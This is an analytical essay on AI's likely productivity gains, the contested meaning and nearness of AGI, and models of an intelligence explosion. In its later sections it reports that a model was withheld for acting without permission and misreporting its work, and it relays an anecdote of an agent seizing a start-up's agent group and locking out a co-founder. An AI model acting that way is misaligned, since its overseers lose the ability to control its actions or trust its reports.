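Productivity here means total factor productivity. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace Acemoglu's inputs to their sources. One study found that exposed tasks, which language models could speed up substantially, make up 19.9% of GDP. AI is profitable in 23% of them, a share taken from research on computer vision, so the profitable tasks make up 4.6% of GDP. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, the average of two experiments in customer service and professional writing. Labour is 57% of the total cost, so AI cuts the total cost of these tasks by about 15%.

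Multiplying these inputs gives 0.70%. Acemoglu's published figure is 0.66%, which implies an overall saving of 14.4%. Either way, AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to productivity growth each year, too little to detect in official statistics. Aghion and Bunel keep the equation but change three of the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
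| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | A study of the abilities that jobs require |
| Share where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | Computing costs fall by 22% a year |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | An experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu left out |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | None |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

Exposure makes the most difference, tripling the estimate on its own, but it is also the least well supported of the new inputs. The 60% is a share of tasks, whereas the equation requires a share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two are similar. Their case on profitability is stronger, because the 23% applies only at the costs of the time, and holding it fixed for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Combining the lowest and highest values in the literature, they get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

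Progress since 2024 makes Acemoglu's first two inputs, the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of those in which AI is profitable, look too low. Both predate agents that finish programming tasks alone, and such agents widen the range of work that AI can do at a profit. The labour saving has changed less. If developers' hours stayed the same, the rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found would mean 64% less labour per commit, but the saving per release is only 23%, slightly below Acemoglu's 27%. With 60% of tasks exposed, AI profitable in 80% of them and the labour saving left at 27%, the equation gives a gain of 7.4% over ten years. So the gain could be ten times Acemoglu's even with human bottlenecks as tight as those in software, provided that AI reaches most of the economy.

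Most other economists' estimates fall between the two. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, accounts for slow adoption and links between industries, and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use its models, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number. *AI Economics* also explains that such calculations can be too high because speeding up one task doesn't remove other delays. For example, a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for client meetings and court dates.

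Some critics reject the equation itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel name one of them, the automation of research, which could raise the growth rate permanently rather than only while AI spreads. Acemoglu's figure is best read as a forecast for AI that does existing work more cheaply, and it has little bearing on AI that invents things.

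Even the higher estimates look modest as a source of national power. If AI raised American productivity by 6.8% over a decade and did not raise China's at all, the American gain would equal about a year and a half of Chinese growth at 4 to 5%. In practice both countries would benefit, so the gap between them would change by less.

### A delay or a small effect

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a reason to expect larger gains later. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train staff, reorganise work and rebuild its data. National accounts record the cost of this effort but mostly miss the asset it creates. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. When the ten return and the new methods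 make everyone 15% more productive than at the start, output rises to 115 units and measured productivity rises by 28%. The statistics understate productivity growth in the first period and overstate it in the second, so measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

Factory electrification is the standard precedent for delayed gains from AI, because it raised productivity only after owners had rearranged their factories. Aghion and Bunel, who retell the economic historian Paul David's account of it, put the lag between invention and productivity gains at about thirty years. They count from the 1990s, when AI research turned from hand-written rules to machine learning, and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years. That conclusion depends on the starting date, since counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

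A delayed effect and a small one look the same in today's national statistics, and the best way to tell them apart would be to follow the same firms for several years. If the need to reorganise is delaying the gains, output per worker should keep rising the longer a firm uses AI, whereas a small effect would appear early and level off. The developers in He and colleagues' study fit the first pattern, but they work for one company and the measure is pull requests. The Census Bureau could run the test nationally by linking firms' answers about AI to their later sales and payrolls. McKinsey's flat 37% does not show which effect is at work, because recent adopters can offset gains among firms that started earlier.

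New firms offer another test, since they have no old methods to replace. He and colleagues found the gain concentrated in code collections created since 2022 and barely present in older ones, as David's account would predict. But the reason may instead be that AI works better on small, modern code, in which case waiting will not bring the gain to older systems.

The J-curve also requires firms to be investing now. If companies that use AI heavily spend little staff time on training and redesigning work, they are not building the hidden assets that would raise productivity later. If they do invest, productivity should eventually grow faster in the industries that use AI most, such as information and finance, than in others. A similar test for China would need data on output per hour by industry and a representative survey of firms, preferably using the US Census Bureau's question.

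People who think AI's productivity gains are delayed should also say how long they would wait for those gains before changing their minds. Otherwise, any number of disappointing years can be explained as the bottom of the J-curve. If firms that adopted agents in 2025 are no more productive in 2030 than similar firms that did not, the better explanation would be that the 2025 agents had only a small effect. That result would be weaker evidence about the AI of 2030, because firms may have to reorganise again to use it.

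## Whether AGI and superintelligence are near, or well defined

The second step of the strong claim is that AGI will arrive soon and superintelligence will follow. Most people think nobody has built either yet, but some company executives suggest that AGI is already here or close. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal system by the end of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has declared twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived.

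Some sceptics say that AGI has no definite meaning, others that language models cannot reach it, and others that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. A person can accept one of these objections and reject the others.

### A word with several meanings

Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of AGI. The term can refer to AI that does well-specified tasks as well as a person under supervision, AI that an employer could trust to work unsupervised, or AI that surpasses everyone, which is superintelligence. Brockman was probably using the first meaning, while people who deny that AGI exists usually mean one of the others.

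The American government has made the terminology more confusing. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae, the order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, and so would include software that recommends films. A federal document about winning the race to superintelligence may therefore refer only to ordinary AI.

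Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this problem an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. They add that vaguely worded claims are hard to refute because their defenders can always choose a meaning that fits the evidence. They write about researchers' aims, but the argument also applies to governments. Washington and Beijing could both announce that they aim to reach AGI first while working towards different things.

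OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong financial reason to settle on a definition of AGI, but they kept changing it. Their partnership included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in wording. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which was too loose for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined it instead as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until an expert panel verified that AGI existed. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) stated that the payments would run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Both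 Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The companies were also renegotiating cloud and licensing rights, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been their main reason for dropping the clause.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", think a better definition would not help. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay of May 2025 in their newsletter, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else, and because the bomb affected the war at once. They expect AGI to have neither property, and they sort its definitions into three groups:

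- Definitions by impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the world rather than the AI. A laboratory cannot test whether a system outperforms medical researchers, for instance, because the answer depends partly on whether society lets AI run experiments on patients.
- Definitions by internal workings require AI to understand or reason as people do, which is very hard to observe.
- Definitions by behaviour rely on tests, and companies can build systems that pass the tests without being much use elsewhere.

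They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. Brockman's remark fits this, since he was guessing what people would say in a few years.

### Measuring generality

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of human abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological model behind most modern intelligence tests, and adapts those tests for AI. Each of ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

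| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The 33 signatories include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who thinks superhuman AI could be close. People can evidently agree on what would count as AGI even when they disagree about how near it is.

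The total depends heavily on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent at all, however fast it is. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter way of combining the abilities. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

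**AGI score = (average of each ability's score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)**

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. Smaller values of *p* penalise weak abilities more. For the figures in the table, *p* = 0.5 gives GPT-5 49% and GPT-4 15%. As *p* approaches zero, a single ability with a score of zero pulls the overall score to zero, which happens to both models. The same test results can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or at zero, depending on the choice of *p*.

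The definition also omits the ability to act independently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this leaves unclear whether a system that does well only when prompted would qualify. A state could gain a great deal from AI that answers every question correctly, but it would still need people to set the tasks and check the results, and the number of people available would limit what the state could do.

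These arguments imply that "reaching AGI first" is not a clear finish line, but gradual change can still shift power. Britain industrialised gradually and still became the leading economy. Hendrycks and colleagues also list several kinds of AI that matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI. One could plan and carry out cyberattacks on power grids or defence networks, and another could do all the research needed to build better AI without human help. Either would be easier to recognise than AGI. The strong claim depends on systems like these, not on the term AGI, but its supporters would have to show that each of these abilities was coming and that a lead in it would last.

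Some scholars go further and treat AGI mainly as a sales pitch. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" keeps investors interested by placing its promises so far in the future that nobody can check them. This describes promises to transform civilisation quite well, but not a forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026, which will soon fail or force OpenAI to explain what it has built. An investor's reasons for spreading a prediction are also weak evidence of whether it is true.

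### The objections of LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has made the best-known technical objection. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that human-level AI will need "world models", which learn to predict the effects of actions. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of someone pushing a table with an object on it. He said no text explains that the object moves with the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

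LeCun has also argued that language models must fail on long tasks because they produce their output piece by piece. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that an answer of *n* pieces is entirely right is:

**P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n***

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each piece of an answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces will be entirely right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the model's errors are never caught.

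That assumption did not hold for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, released in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct a day after its release. If Claude had made one uncorrected error in every million lines, LeCun's formula would have given the proof about a one in 24 million chance of being correct. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so a model can replace them.

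Claude had help from a human mathematician. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a chain of transformations that could replace its central technique. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense", because he had not yet mastered that mathematics. The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

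Marcus made more specific predictions. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Two months later, he listed five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check. The last prediction looks unlikely to hold. The Riemann proof does not quite refute it, because Claude helped to write a new proof, while the prediction was about translating any existing one. AI is still far from being able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

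### Three measures of progress

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, have risen quickly since then. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the test saturated. Epoch had corrected some problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for a rise of that size.

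METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Main limitation |
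|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Closed puzzles with fixed rules |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Problems with definite answers |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | Too few long tasks to measure more |

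Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a different "harness", the software that feeds a model information and carries out its moves. This harness used features that OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one may be more relevant for judging what AI can do for a government, because a government would use the best harness it could get. The organisers told Live Science that even a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI, because the real world is far more open-ended than the puzzles.

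*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) describes estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and the measure has now reached that limit. The time horizon doubled at least four times in about 13 months, but the measure can no longer show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

A long 50% horizon can also hide poor reliability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of work, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of pieces of text. Under this formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The 16-hour figure is useful to someone who can check the result and run the model again, but the 14-minute figure is more relevant to work that must be right the first time, as in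 surgery or a missile warning centre. The formula also counts against LeCun's argument, because he treats the error rate as fixed, while a 16-fold increase in the horizon means that the failure rate per minute has fallen to one-sixteenth of its former level.

AI still has large gaps in work outside the laboratory. In Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers, AI multiplied lines of code by 17 but software releases by only 1.3. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Infobae, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. A model that does this falls short of the second kind of AGI, the employee trusted with the keys. In the same month as the Riemann proof, thezvi judged AI "remarkably bad" at writing prose.

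The strongest remaining technical objection concerns learning. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Narayanan and Kapoor also call learning on the job an open research problem. The published scores end with GPT-5, from August 2025, so they don't measure how much of the gap later models have closed.

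LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026, and Marcus rejected the claim that Astra is AGI. Both could be right about language models by themselves. Today's systems also use search engines, code and proof checkers, which Marcus regards as support for his view that AI needs explicit symbols and rules. That is a fair point about the science of intelligence, but it matters less to US–China competition, because a system that combines language models with these tools would be just as useful to whoever had it.

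### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory does not depend on any limit to what AI can do. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products in organisations as separate stages. Methods may improve very fast, but the later stages require firms to retrain staff and reorganise, and governments to settle law and liability. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. If growth did speed up, the slowest sector would soon hold back the rest. They add that making discoveries easier would not speed up science much, because science is not limited by a lack of new findings.

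Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing people, which AI can do only if somebody lets it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold that permission however capable AI becomes. They expect businesses to want oversight out of self-interest, and regulation to strengthen that incentive.

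Several events of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor. If AGI were a milestone, Brockman's announcement should have changed what other people did, but it is hard to find a business or government that acted on it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of specific faults, as the two expect companies to do. The Riemann proof shows that even a major discovery may have no immediate use. It is among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

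Other events fit the theory less well. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, and took this as a sign that general ability is hard to turn into a product. By November 2026, according to thezvi, purchases by AI agents had grown 80-fold in three months because ordinary customers were starting to find the agents helpful. The total was still too small to affect the economy, but it had taken about eighteen months to go from a missing product to rapid adoption.

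Oversight has also been less secure than the theory suggests. By late November, about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had released a successor that thezvi calls Astra 6.2. A co-founder of one start-up then said that an agent running on that model had taken over the company's group of AI agents, frozen the one in charge and locked another co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. This is one anecdote from social media, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the fault lay in the design, because the company had given its agents too much access. But nobody there had decided to put that agent in charge, so people can hand power to a capable system through carelessness as well as by choice.

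The theory is less convincing about governments than about businesses. A company that deploys unreliable AI risks lawsuits and lost customers, but a general who believes that the other side is about to automate its cyber operations has reasons to accept the risk, and no regulator has authority over both countries. Such an operation also wouldn't have to wait for thousands of firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might cause sudden effects even if most of the economy adopted it slowly, and they want an early-warning system for it. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform either economy within a few years, but it applies much less to a small number of powerful systems controlled by a state.

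### What forecasters expect, and of what

Forecasts of AGI run from this year to the middle of the century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI executives, as reported by TMTPost | An internal AGI system | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Futures, in the scenario *AI 2027* | AI does all the work of the best programmers | March 2027 |
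| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, two exams and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

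Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's forecast and one by Bengio, who gave a 95% interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and its dates are from July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of prediction. AI Futures is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI.

The institute's definition is by far the most demanding, because AI would not meet it if the best people in even one profession were still better. Its dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Together, the two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Metaculus's definition requires less intellectual skill but also a robot that can build a model car, so its later date could depend on progress in robotics. None of these forecasts covers superintelligence, on which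 the strong claim mostly depends.

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Sceptics have made the same mistake. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, based its prediction partly on poor scores on earlier ARC-AGI tests, which it treated as a low bar. The prediction could still come true, but models now do well on a harder test in the same series.

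The laboratories and their former employees have more often erred the other way, by predicting change too early, especially in work. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after the later deadline, AI was writing a little over 80% of the code at Anthropic, which probably uses AI more than almost any other company. When AI Futures checked its scenario in early 2026, it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the programming milestone of March 2027 would slip by about a year, to the spring of 2028. That is a small error for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but Aschenbrenner expects a lead of about that length to be decisive.

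## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The third step of the strong claim is that a lead compounds, which would happen fastest through an intelligence explosion. Without one, a lead of months stays small, and the rival has time to copy the leader's advances.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea that AI could speed up its own development to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Amodei has applied the same reasoning to competition, saying that once AI helps to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

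Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI research could speed itself up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey about what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half of the participants gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

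### Diminishing returns against a growing workforce

Most of the dispute concerns software, meaning algorithms, training methods and everything in AI apart from the chips, because it can be improved without building factories. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

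Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would speed up the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, progress slows down, because two AIs need three months for the six papers and four AIs need four and a half months for the eighteen. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the same pattern continues, each doubling is quicker than the last, and efficiency mathematically becomes infinite eight months after the start.

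The quantity *r* summarises the balance between the two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. One doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of research, and the amount of work per doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) each time. Meanwhile the number of AI researchers doubles. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives:

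**time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before = 2^(1/*r* − 1)**

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

### What acceleration does to a lead

A six-month lead makes the leader's systems twice as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three. The gap in capability can therefore keep growing even while the follower stays exactly six months behind.

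The size of the leader's advantage depends on *r*. The table below shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the rival's. It assumes that the leader automates its research and its software efficiency then doubles in the first month, a starting speed that Forethought uses as an example. The rival has the same number of chips, starts on the same path six months later and copies nothing from the leader.

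| *r* | When the rival starts | Six months later | Eighteen months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 590 | No finite answer | No finite answer |
| 1.0 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.8 | About 21 | About 5.5 | About 2.5 |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about nine months, so it must stop being accurate before then. The bottom row may matter more. Even with no explosion, the leader's software is briefly 21 times as efficient, before the follower makes the same improvements and most of the advantage disappears. The leader would have a few months to do something lasting. An *r* below 1 therefore weakens the strong claim less than is commonly assumed, because the claim fails for a permanent lead but a temporary one could still be dangerous.

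However, the table measures how much AI labour a chip can supply, and 21 times as much AI labour does not make a country 21 times as powerful. The table also assumes that the rival has as many chips as the leader.

### Estimates of *r*

AI does not yet do all of its own research, so *r* has to be estimated from the record of human research. If efficiency in a field doubles every nine months while total research effort doubles every 12.6 months, *r* is 1.4. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's more careful estimates of this kind for several fields.

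| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 | 77% |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 61% |

Four of the five estimates are above 1. Image recognition is the closest to today's AI, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion. For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high.

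Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting the people who published on the subject, but doubling the number of authors may not double the effort. It also measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. OpenAI found that training and running efficiency improved at similar rates in image recognition, so this second problem may be small.

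The growth of computing power is a larger one. Researchers had more of it every year, and some of their discoveries may have been easy ideas that worked only on bigger machines. If computing power stopped growing, that supply would run out. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess from roughly 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at 2 it takes 71% as long.

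The published estimates also provide little independent confirmation of each other. Davidson and Tom Houlden acknowledge in their follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

### Chips as a bottleneck

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and tests use a lot of computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

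Whether this stops an explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace compute, which is again an elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose the two matter equally at the start. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips produce slightly less than twice as much research, and no number of researchers can produce more than twice as much. If σ is 2, the same increase in researchers produces about 30 times as much research. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, an explosion requires research to become so much easier as algorithms improve that even a fixed number of human researchers would set one off. They consider that implausible. When σ is above 1, the bottleneck does not prevent an explosion, and whether one happens depends on the balance that *r* describes.

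The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. The resulting estimate was 2.58.

A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, which grew enormously. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while a leading model needs a hundred times as much, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. They estimated σ at −0.10 when they counted experiments instead of raw compute. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing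 without extra experiments.

The second result has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This meant that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio moved. The first result also uses these rough figures but relies on them less. Because the study covers only four companies and has poor data, it clarifies the disagreement more than it resolves it.

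Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. AI researchers could catch bugs before running an experiment, stop failing runs early and choose more informative tests. They could also experiment on small systems and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But it is easier to predict how a familiar method will behave at a larger scale than to find out whether a new method works there at all.

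More efficient software also reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size. But if a company uses the same improvements to build a larger leading model, experiments close to that model's size need correspondingly more computing, and the company can run no more of them than before. AI systems that do research could avoid this limit if they increasingly surpassed people at learning from small experiments. If they cannot, progress will depend on the supply of chips, and the country with more of them will have the advantage even if its algorithms are no better.

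### The time each generation takes

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. Rendall and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is possible, list his paper among what may be the strongest arguments against it.

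The fact that ideas get harder to find is already part of *r*, so it does not settle much on its own. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly they get harder to find. Even when *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 40% more research than the last, and progress still accelerates. Thorstad's point about computing resources is harder to answer. If every doubling of efficiency makes AI smarter by the same small step, then efficiency can explode while intelligence rises steadily.

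Ord makes a similar distinction between making AI more efficient and making it smarter. Most recent models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same AI gets cheaper to run, and he notes that the lack of models of an intelligence explosion remains an important gap. He regards efficiency models as a kind of lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. An earlier paper, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), argued that a technological explosion would certainly involve much faster thinking but not necessarily greater intelligence.

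Ord's main objection concerns what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, like compound interest added at every instant. In reality, somebody has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. If each round takes at least a fixed time, only a finite number can happen in a year, so capability cannot reach infinity by a particular date, however large each improvement is.

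Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show what an infinite result would require. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. This works only if there is no limit to how short each round of improvement can become. Designing a new technology for making chips can take decades, and training a large model takes months. A company can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system.

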